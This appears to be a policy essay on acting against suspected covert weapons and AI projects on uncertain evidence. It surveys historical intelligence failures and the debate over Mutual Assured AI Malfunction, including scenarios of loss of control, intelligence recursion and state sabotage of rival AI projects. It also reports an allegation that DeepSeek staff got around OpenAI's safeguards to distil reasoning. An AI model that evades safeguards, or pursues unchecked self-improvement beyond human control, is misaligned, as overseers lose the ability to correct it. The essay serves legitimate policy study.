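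Nobody died in the Yinhe incident, but the United States lost credibility. Tkacik said Chinese officials brought it up from then on whenever Americans claimed to have intelligence. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that the embarrassment would make his own side "super-cautious". A false positive can therefore lead to false negatives later, because the suspected government dismisses new claims and the accuser hesitates to raise them.

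### Kumchang-ni: a negotiated visit to empty tunnels

Five years later the United States was using satellites to watch a huge excavation at Kumchang-ni in North Korea. The country had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and two power reactors, and a hidden reactor would have broken that deal. Suspicion grew when analysts learned that the military construction crew had also built the country's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* adds South Korean reports of high-voltage wire, a large military guard and a cavern big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. One opposition politician in Seoul predicted enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year.

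American officials disagreed about how strong the evidence was. Charles Kartman, the envoy who went to North Korea to ask about the site, spoke of "compelling evidence" in CBS News' *The Last Front Of The Cold War*. The White House (1998) said there were suspicions about the site's intended use "but not conclusive evidence".

North Korea refused to let anyone in without payment, and reportedly wanted up to $300 million if the suspicions turned out to be unfounded, according to The Independent's *Koreans refuse access to `reactor'*. The accuser would have paid only for a false alarm, which makes the demand more reasonable than it sounds. The United States rejected it, but the two sides had a deal by March 1999. The Arms Control Association reported that North Korea would get an American project to help it grow potatoes, and that large food shipments, which Washington insisted were purely humanitarian,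 would continue. NTI puts the food sent after the visit at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million.

A team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site in May 1999. They measured and filmed every underground area and chose their own route and pace, according to the official statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Most of the tunnels were still bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The US government concluded that the space was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and badly designed for extracting plutonium from used fuel, though substantial changes could make it usable. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

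The visit settled the question about Kumchang-ni at little cost, and it is the best precedent for inspecting before doing anything harsher. But it did not clear North Korea, which was working on uranium enrichment at other sites in the same years. American officials confronted it about that only in 2002. The visit also came nine months after the suspicion became public. With a delay that long, a secret AI training run could have ended months before inspectors arrived.

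### Al-Shifa: a missile strike and one soil sample

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The CIA had reported that soil from near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve gas VX. Other reports connected Osama bin Laden's money to the factory.

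The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, reconstructed the decision. Two days before the embassy bombings, White House counterterrorism staff had written that bin Laden "almost certainly" had access to VX made in Sudan. Senior State Department officials thought they had reached a similar view independently, but both groups were probably relying on the same report. Mary McCarthy, who handled intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, warned that the government would need "much better intelligence on this facility" before considering any options. Clinton did take a tannery off the target list because bombing it would have killed uninvolved people without hurting bin Laden much.

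Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told the inquiry that he had imagined sparing the factory and then learning two weeks later that someone had released nerve gas in the New York subway. This is the minimax-regret method applied to only one scenario. If he had also considered that the missiles might hit a medicine factory, he might have thought it worth waiting for a second soil sample.

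The Independent reported that after the strike on al-Shifa, an American official claimed "high confidence" that the plant made a VX ingredient and said the government had seen no commercial products from it. In fact, the plant was a major supplier of Sudan's medicines. The missiles killed a night watchman, and nobody has reliably counted the people harmed by the loss of the drugs. The Los Angeles Times (1998) noted that al-Shifa had not been among the Sudanese sites previously suspected of chemical weapons work.

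Later tests also cast doubt on the soil sample. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) describes tests that European laboratories ran for the factory's owner, Salah Idris. When chemists added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, less than 2 per cent of it was left after five days, whereas the American laboratory had reportedly analysed its sample a month after collection. EMPTA breaks down into a substance that should last for years, but none of the samples from the ruins contained either chemical. Idris had a stake in the results, but the American government could have answered him by letting outsiders test its own sample. It refused, according to Human Rights Watch. It also rejected Sudan's request for a UN investigation.

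The question is not completely settled. A former al-Qaeda member later testified about chemical weapons work in Khartoum, which The New York Review of Books treats as partial corroboration of the American claim. But al-Qaeda could have done that work there without using this factory. Clinton, Berger and the CIA director all stood by their judgement, while the 9/11 Commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support it. The Commission also thought the dispute over the evidence had probably influenced later decisions about using force against bin Laden, although Berger said he had not felt constrained.

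### Iraq: one programme missed and another imagined

In November 1990, during the crisis over Kuwait, American analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the 1991 war, they learned that Iraq had been pursuing a wide range of enrichment methods and had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected", according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official inquiry into later intelligence on Iraq. The mistake did little damage because a coalition went to war with Iraq over Kuwait and bombed most of the important nuclear sites. If Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait, the programme might have continued undetected.

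The analysts were determined not to repeat this error. Through the 1990s they found no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme, but they couldn't rule it out. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be for 81-millimetre rockets. In 1996 Iraq had declared to inspectors that it had rockets with tubes of exactly the same size and material.

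A joint estimate by American intelligence agencies in October 2002 stated with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Department of Energy rejected the main evidence, Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, but agreed with the conclusion because of other purchases and activity. An official who counted the agencies on each side would therefore have missed how weak the case was.

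The tubes also show how hard it can be to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the suspicion were false. CIA analysts argued that Iraq had demanded tubes far more precise than any rocket needed. After the invasion, American investigators found several mundane explanations. Iraqi engineers wanted more accurate rockets, some asked for tight specifications to look effective, and the lead production engineer feared a demanding boss. Outside analysts were unlikely to think of the last two. If analysts overlook innocent explanations, their likelihood ratio will be too high, so they should probably allow for ones they haven't thought of.

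The inquiry's most serious criticism was that analysts reversed the burden of proof. They began with a reasonable suspicion, which gradually became a presumption, and then wanted evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story". This is inconsistent with probability theory, because if an admission would have raised the probability of a nuclear programme, a denial has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly when the speaker often lies.

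Nearly all the information on alleged mobile laboratories for biological weapons came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings repeated the same themes so often that a single source could look like several.

The government also had better evidence, from inspections, before it went to war. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. In March 2003 its director told the Security Council that he had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded later that month. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

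The inquiry told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements on Iraqi weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. The inquiry found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. But its mandate did not cover how politicians had used the intelligence, so this finding doesn't clear them of misusing it.

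### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. The convention had no inspectors, and analysts couldn't tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant in satellite images.

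In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident and raised the matter the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax does spread that way, and some respected Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the explanation plausible. The suspicion remained unresolved for a decade.

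The evidence eventually came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute. He defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme in detail. Britain and the United States protested privately, partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and were allowed to visit four sites in 1991, where Soviet officials hid what they could. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Two years later Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility.

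The programme had run for about 20 years and employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments waited about 15 years for a senior defector. Many employees did not know the purpose of their work, and the security services watched those who did, so their silence was poor evidence that the programme did not exist.

This may be the closest historical parallel to a covert AI project. The equipment had ordinary uses, the cover story was scientifically respectable, and outsiders could see the buildings without learning what went on in them.

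### Al-Kibar: the same evidence and two responses

By 2006 American analysts had found a large, plain building near al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria, but they could not tell what it was for. In the spring of 2007 they obtained dozens of photographs taken with handheld cameras, some from inside the building. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), an intelligence official explained that analysts had matched the doors, windows and air ducts to those in satellite images, which made them confident that the photographs showed the same building. The photographs included a reactor vessel with its openings arranged like those of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, and the site had no power lines leading out of it.

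The agencies gave President Bush four conclusions and a separate confidence level for each.

| Conclusion | Confidence before the strike |
|---|---|
| The building contained a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear matters | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor was meant to produce fuel for nuclear weapons | Low |

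The last rating was low because nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium or any work on a bomb. The officials stressed that they still believed the conclusion, since they could see no other sensible use for the reactor. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the day of the briefing, said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The low rating came up only when reporters asked about weapons. One weak point was that officials gave few details of why the reactor was unsuitable for civilian research, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* noted.

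The Bush administration preferred diplomacy backed by a threat of force to get Syria's reactor dismantled or disabled before it started. In his 2010 memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush recalled telling Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. This was four years after the invasion of Iraq, and the existence of a weapons programme was the point on which the agencies had the least evidence.

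Israel saw Syria's reactor as a threat to its existence and expected it to start within weeks or months. Once it was running, bombing it could have spread radioactive material. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. American officials said that Israel had neither sought nor received their approval.

Both governments had essentially the same estimate of p, but Israel saw the stakes differently. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States, which raised the benefit of a correct strike. A mistaken strike also seemed likely to do less harm than one at al-Shifa, because the photographs had nearly ruled out a harmless factory and the building was remote. The greatest danger was a war with Syria. Israel reduced it by saying nothing in public, and the United States kept the evidence secret for seven months so that Syria would feel less pressure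 to retaliate.

Syria denied having a reactor, blew up the remains and put up another building on the site. International inspectors later found particles of processed uranium there, and in 2011 concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. No one has published proof of a Syrian bomb design. Israel's decision looked even wiser after Islamic State seized much of eastern Syria in 2014, but nobody could have counted on that happening when Israel acted in 2007.

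### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Almost everyone agreed about Iran's nuclear material, which international inspectors had been measuring for years, but governments disagreed about whether Iran had decided to make a bomb. By June 2025 the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount that inspectors treat as enough for one bomb.

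Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without such weapons. Israel said it had new intelligence that Iranian scientists were moving towards a bomb, but published little of it. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. President Trump dismissed Gabbard's assessment and sent American bombers against three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

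Both positions were consistent with the same facts. The American assessment was a strong argument for waiting if the threshold for action was a decision by Iran to build a bomb. If the threshold was instead how quickly Iran could build one after deciding to, its uranium mattered more than any judgement of its intentions. A government setting a threshold for AI would also have to choose whether to base it on what a rival is doing or on what the rival could soon do.

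The damage was also uncertain. In an early, low-confidence assessment, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. The CIA's director said that rebuilding the main facilities would take years, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. After the strikes, Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, so they could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was, and some of the best evidence about the programme was lost.

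On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger campaign that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The strikes of June 2025 had postponed the next war by about eight months at most and had not settled the argument about what Iran intended. They achieved less than the single raid on al-Kibar, which destroyed the only known reactor of its kind in Syria. Iran had several sites, trained scientists and a stock of material that it could move. In this respect, a covert AI project whose owners had copied the model's weights would resemble Iran's programme more than Syria's.

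### DeepSeek and the restricted chips

No government has publicly confirmed a covert AI project of the kind imagined at site X. The nearest case is probably that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best American reasoning models. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

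DeepSeek had hidden very little. In December 2024 it had published a technical report on V3, the model it built R1 on, including the number of chips and the hours they ran. An early version of R1 had been available since November. Specialists had been following the company for months, so officials and investors who were surprised had mostly failed to read public documents. They also misread DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million figure, which covered the computing time for V3's training but not the earlier research, the staff or the purchase of the chips.

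The training would still have been hard to detect by satellite. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for the equivalent of 57 days. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip assumed for site X, such a cluster draws about 2.7 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite searches reliably find one. If DeepSeek had published nothing, foreign governments might have needed an insider to learn of the run.

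American officials soon alleged that DeepSeek had used restricted chips. The word covers several different situations. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Estimated number | When sales to China needed an American licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | From 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | From October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | From April 2025 |
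| H100 | 10,000 | From 2022, before large-scale deliveries began |

A company could have bought the first three types legally before those dates. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, clearly suggest smuggling or renting abroad, and the figures are estimates. If a politician truthfully said that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips that were now restricted, listeners could wrongly conclude that it had smuggled them all.

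Trade figures were ambiguous too. Singapore accounted for a rapidly growing share of Nvidia's sales but received less than 2 per cent of its shipments by value, which some members of Congress found suspicious. But multinational companies often use Singapore as a billing address for goods that go elsewhere. Better evidence came in February 2025, when Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Media reports connected the case to DeepSeek.

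In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used legally acquired H800s. In February 2026 another American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, but would not say how the government knew. The claims may well be true, given how much smuggling investigators have documented. But neither official released documents that outsiders could check, so the public has so far had to take the claims on trust, as it did with the soil from al-Shifa.

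In a separate accusation, OpenAI told members of Congress that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to collect its models' reasoning, which they could use to train their own models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI could see the activity on its own accounts, so it had better evidence than an outside observer of a data centre. It described suspicious accounts and similar phrasing in R1's answers, but outsiders could not examine the account records.

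Washington's main response was a general export control, which did not require proof against DeepSeek. In April 2025 it began to require licences for H20 chip sales to any buyer in China, then said in July that it would allow the sales again. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200. Officials can impose a general control without identifying the guilty company, but it also restricts companies that did nothing wrong. In this case the government relaxed the control for commercial and diplomatic reasons before anyone had settled the original allegations.

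### What the cases can teach about AI

| Case | Main evidence | Stated confidence | Response | What proved true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | No sign of a coordinated programme | Bomb unlikely before the late 1990s | None aimed at the hidden work before the war | A large, varied programme | A near miss, then excessive suspicion |
| Soviet biological weapons | Anthrax outbreak, later a defector | Suspicion until 1989 | Private protests, then visits | A vast programme | About 20 years of illegal work |
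| Yinhe, 1993 | Several "credible" sources | "Solid gold" | Accusation and agreed search | No chemicals at the time of the search | American credibility |
| Al-Shifa, 1998 | One soil sample, financial links | "High confidence" | Missile strike | No confirmed nerve-gas work | A death and a medicine factory |
| Kumchang-ni, 1998–99 | Tunnels, dams, the construction crew | "Compelling" or "not conclusive" | Negotiated visit | Empty tunnels | Months of talks |
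| Iraq, 2002–03 | Aluminium tubes, other purchases, informants | "Moderate" on the nuclear programme | Invasion | No nuclear programme since 1991 | A long war |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Photographs from inside | High for a reactor, low for weapons | American diplomacy planned, Israeli strike | Very likely a reactor | No wider war |
| Iran, 2025 | Measured uranium stock | No bomb under construction, according to US agencies | Israeli and American strikes | Uranium real, intentions disputed | Over 1,000 deaths, uranium unaccounted for |
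| DeepSeek, 2025–26 | Public papers, unpublished intelligence on chips | Firm claims without a probability | General chip controls, later relaxed | Model real, chip claims unproven in public | Lost sales for Nvidia, no settled answer |

The share of false alarms in this table is an unreliable base rate because governments hide some of their successes, while mistakes such as bombing a medicine factory are hard to hide. Suppose agencies had raised 100 alarms and 80 were right, but the public learned of only 5 per cent of the correct alarms and half of the false ones. The public record would contain four correct alarms and ten false ones, so the agencies would seem to be right 29 per cent of the time instead of 80. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because every list omits the programmes that nobody discovered.

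The cases also influenced one another. The surprise of 1991 made analysts too suspicious in 2002, and the Iraq war then made an American president demand more evidence about Syria. The nine cases therefore provide less information than nine independent ones would. A government that had just bombed a harmless data centre would probably be slower to act on its next warning, regardless of its written threshold.

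Nuclear cases are particularly misleading about how much physical evidence to expect from a secret AI programme. Uranium particles are hard to clean up completely and can show inspectors that someone has handled nuclear material. At Kumchang-ni, measuring the site was enough to show that a plutonium reactor would not fit. No comparable measurement could clear site X, because the same chips might serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day. A photograph from inside was very valuable at al-Kibar, but at site X it would show only rows of ordinary servers.

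The mistakes in reasoning from these cases are more relevant to secret AI development than the physical evidence is. Analysts studying site X could count one report twice, as officials probably did before the al-Shifa strike, or dismiss a cloud company's denial as a cover story, as the CIA did with Iraq's denials. The nearest equivalent of the al-Kibar photographs would be training logs or source code copied by an insider. Analysts would have to check these against other records, because a log file is much easier to fake than a reactor.

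## The dispute over sabotaging a rival's AI project on uncertain evidence

Governments decided whether to attack al-Shifa, al-Kibar and Iran's nuclear sites one case at a time. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, would make the threat of sabotage permanent. Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Most of the proposal's critics agree that states may be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects, but doubt that a state could see enough of a rival's project to know when to act.

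### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state with sole control of a superintelligence could build weapons its rivals can't counter, or could lose control of the system. Because either outcome would threaten every other state's survival, they predict that rivals will disable such a project before it succeeds. A government that foresees this has less reason to start one. The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

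Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everybody would notice, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) it threatens to strike first, based on its judgement of how far a rival's research has got. That judgement can be uncertain even when the project isn't secret, because everyone may know where a laboratory is without knowing how close it is to superintelligence.

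MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes the proposal as a series of escalating steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, and finally hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether anything harsher is necessary. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a longer list that includes assassinating researchers and exploding a nuclear weapon high above a country to wreck its electronics.

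Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise the risk of hitting the wrong target. They want states to learn to tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs consumer services. They also suggest building data centres far from towns and developing inspections that AI could help carry out. Hendrycks's main example of a project worth disrupting is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A chatbot service could use the same chips, so an attacker would have to know what the chips were doing.

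A red line is an act that a state says will trigger its response. It doesn't specify the action threshold, which is how sure the state must be that the act has happened before it responds. If Washington announced that it would sabotage any intelligence recursion in China, Beijing still wouldn't know whether Washington would act on a 20 per cent probability or wait for 90. Most of the debate has been about where to draw red lines, but the danger to innocent sites depends at least as much on the action threshold.

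### Whether rivals can see each other's progress

Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case that intelligence agencies can't reliably track a rival's AI progress, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, and his centre funds it.) Arnold first objects that MAIM relies too much on watching chips, computing power and data centres. Agencies can watch these, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model architectures and better use of data, and his main example is DeepSeek's R1.

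Arnold gives an example of each kind of error. In the false positive, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington starts carrying out its sabotage plans, and China retaliates. In the false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first. Counting chips more accurately would prevent neither mistake. China would need a huge stockpile for the cloud service too, so the stockpile's likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning it barely helps analysts tell the two explanations apart. A new architecture may leave no trace in shipping records.

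He also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before foreign analysts had a clear picture. The fastest scenarios last minutes, hours or days. Even if nothing so fast ever happens, governments know that it might, so a government with only a hint that a rival was close would have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking at once.

Work on advanced models is also scattered across at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites, and others in allied countries. Arnold thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because security at American laboratories is lax while Chinese firms work closely with a state that watches people freely. In that case, even if both governments used the same threshold for action under MAIM, the one with poorer intelligence would be more likely to sabotage an innocent site or miss a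 real project.

Spying can itself cause escalation. A government that catches a foreign agent in a laboratory can't easily tell whether the agent came to monitor the project or to copy it. Each side also has good reason to publish false information that makes its progress look slower than it is. If the other side discovers the deception, it will trust the next reassurance less.

The point about scattered work looks weakest for now, because the largest training runs still need enormous clusters, which satellites find fairly reliably. A dozen laboratories are also not many for a superpower's intelligence service to monitor. The objection about chips and data centres is much harder to answer, because it applies even when analysts have found every building.

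### Red lines and the limits of sabotage

MIRI disagrees with MAIM but does not oppose all use of force, since its own draft treaty permits attacks on data centres as a last resort. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: a state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor the line, and both sides must understand it.

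MIRI doubts that an intelligence recursion meets these conditions. It comes very late, because AI systems that write ordinary software are only a short step from those that could improve themselves. Progress is also gradual. If AI did 30 per cent of a laboratory's research one year, then 50, then 70, no single point would clearly justify an attack. A laboratory that builds a better programming model for its customers will usually have built a better AI researcher too. A foreign agency would have to judge all this from a distance, when even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do and often improve it after training.

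Proponents of MAIM answer that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since the state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but MIRI admits that this kind of blackmail seems to have no precedent.

It proposes drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of many chips in one place, both of which analysts could detect far more easily. However, the hypothetical site X would cross that line even if it were an ordinary cloud facility, so a violation would be easier to establish but would be much weaker evidence of danger.

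MIRI also doubts that sabotage would achieve much. Engineers whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In a small sample of war games about AI, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. If sabotage averts little of the harm, a government needs a high probability that its intelligence is correct to justify it.

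Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also objected in March 2025 that the threat of having its AI programme destroyed gives a state little reason to halt it, since the state loses the programme either way. Mazarr restates much of their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Rivals would study each other with near paranoia, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

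Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, faster in some fields than in others. If so, waiting or missing any one step would do limited harm. James Fearon takes a similar view of the stakes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks AI is unlikely to give any state real confidence that it could destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in a first strike. But Mueller warns in another chapter that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true.

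### How well the defenders' reply meets the objections

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered these critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The paper is most convincing on why states would want to interfere with each other's projects, and least convincing on how they would avoid hitting innocent ones.

They agree with Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to escalate too early or by mistake, but their main answer is that these problems make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, because abandoning the proposal would not remove the fear behind it. But Arnold was asking how officials would tell a cloud service from a bid for dominance. They suggest tools that might help later, such as checks on where chips are, but no method that would work today.

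Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state pursuing total dominance is the coercive one, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Even if one accepts this moral argument, it assumes that the attacker has identified the project correctly. If the attacker bombs an ordinary cloud facility by mistake, the self-defence argument does not apply, because the facility's owner was not pursuing dominance.

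Some critics doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. The reply is that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. This seems right about preparation, but an agency with a cyberweapon ready must still persuade a president to use it. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, also questions whether either country could gain a decisive lead when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. Nobody has yet seen this happen, so neither side can prove its point.

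They have a better answer to the complaint that a determined state would race anyway. Sabotage could still slow it down, and the threat might push it towards safer methods or make it spend money on protection. They add that a state which hardens its data centres and dismisses demands for transparency would give others "ample confirmation" of its belligerence. This inference is dangerous because a cautious company also protects its data centres, against thieves and terrorists as well as foreign governments. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends the same precautions to prevent war, by making the United States' AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks. If one government hardens its data centres for this reason and another takes that as proof of belligerence, MAIM will have created a false positive.

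Wildeford and Delaney also objected that a state may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because the risk of losing a project deters its owners regardless of who the saboteur is. But they also want states to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival won't understand the warning if it thinks a cooling system failed by accident, and if it blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against that country.

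They argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Mueller's chapter supports the argument up to a point, since a precise line lets an opponent safely come right up to it. However, a blackout would be obvious to its victims, and the generals would only have to decide how to respond. With a hidden training run, a government is also unsure whether anything has happened. Vague lines make this worse for an innocent state, which can't tell what behaviour to avoid.

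David Abecassis of MIRI warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say months to years, and that if a recursion proved too fast, states could agree on earlier red lines once they had better transparency. They thereby largely concede MIRI's argument for earlier lines, and their reasoning remains circular because they don't explain where the transparency would come from. States could start by threatening only the owners of very large clusters who refuse inspectors, since outsiders can see both the cluster and the refusal. Site X would then be at risk solely because its owner refused inspection.

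### What a low strike threshold does to two fearful states

A government willing to strike on weaker evidence will deter more cheating. To illustrate how much, suppose that 100 rival governments each have one site where they could hide a forbidden project. A successful project would be worth 50 units to 40 of them, 200 units to 30, 500 units to 20 and 5,000 units to the remaining 10. A government would lose 100 units if its site were struck, whether or not it was cheating, and the strike would end any project there. Each government knows how much evidence the watching state requires before striking, and cheats only if it expects to be better off. The error rates are the same as in the earlier example of screening 500 sites.

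| Chance of striking an innocent site | Chance of striking a real project | Governments that cheat | Real projects struck | Real projects missed | Innocent sites struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43% | 60 | 26 | 34 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 73% | 30 | 22 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 95% | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

Moving from the strictest standard of evidence to the 5 per cent row cuts the number of cheats from 60 to 10. It also reduces the total number of strikes, from 26 to about 14, because there are fewer projects to attack. This is the best argument for MAIM. But a third of those strikes hit innocent sites, compared with almost none under the strictest standard. Relaxing the standard again, to 10 per cent, deters nobody else and doubles the number of innocent sites struck. The remaining 10 governments cheat in every row. A state that expected superintelligence to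 bring permanent dominance would probably be one of them.

These figures don't account for how the threat affects the other side's fears. Arnold describes how each government could reason: if they think we are close to superintelligence, they will attack and we will lose, so we should attack first. Each also knows the other can reason this way. The economist Thomas Schelling called the nuclear version of this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

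A small difference in initial fear can decide the outcome. Suppose a government loses 100 units if its rival strikes first, and between 20 and 80 if it strikes first itself, depending on how it expects the rival to retaliate. Each government knows its own loss from striking first and thinks every value in that range is equally likely for the other. It will strike first if it thinks the percentage chance of an enemy attack is higher than the number of units it would lose by striking first.

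Suppose both governments start by putting that chance at 45 per cent. A rival with the same fear would strike only if its own figure were below 45, which has a probability of (45 − 20)/60, or 42 per cent. Each government therefore lowers its estimate to 42 per cent. Repeating the reasoning lowers it to 36, 27, 11 and then zero, and nobody attacks. If they start at 55 per cent instead, the same steps raise the estimate to 58, 64, 73, 89 and then 100 per cent, and both try to strike first.

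A low strike threshold adds to the initial fear because even innocent states may be struck. If the threshold gave an innocent state a 10 per cent chance of being struck by mistake each year, its chance of being struck at least once in five years would be 41 per cent. At 15 per cent a year it would be 56 per cent, which is enough to start the upward spiral in this example. Real governments don't calculate like this, but they do consider what their rivals expect them to do.

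The spiral also requires that striking first protects the attacker, which it may not do in an AI race, because bombing a rival's data centres doesn't destroy its missiles or its hacking teams. Fear may therefore lead states to race and hide more often than to bomb, especially since, as Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block the attack. A state that was already losing might still see an advantage in striking first. In a footnote, Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who would trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

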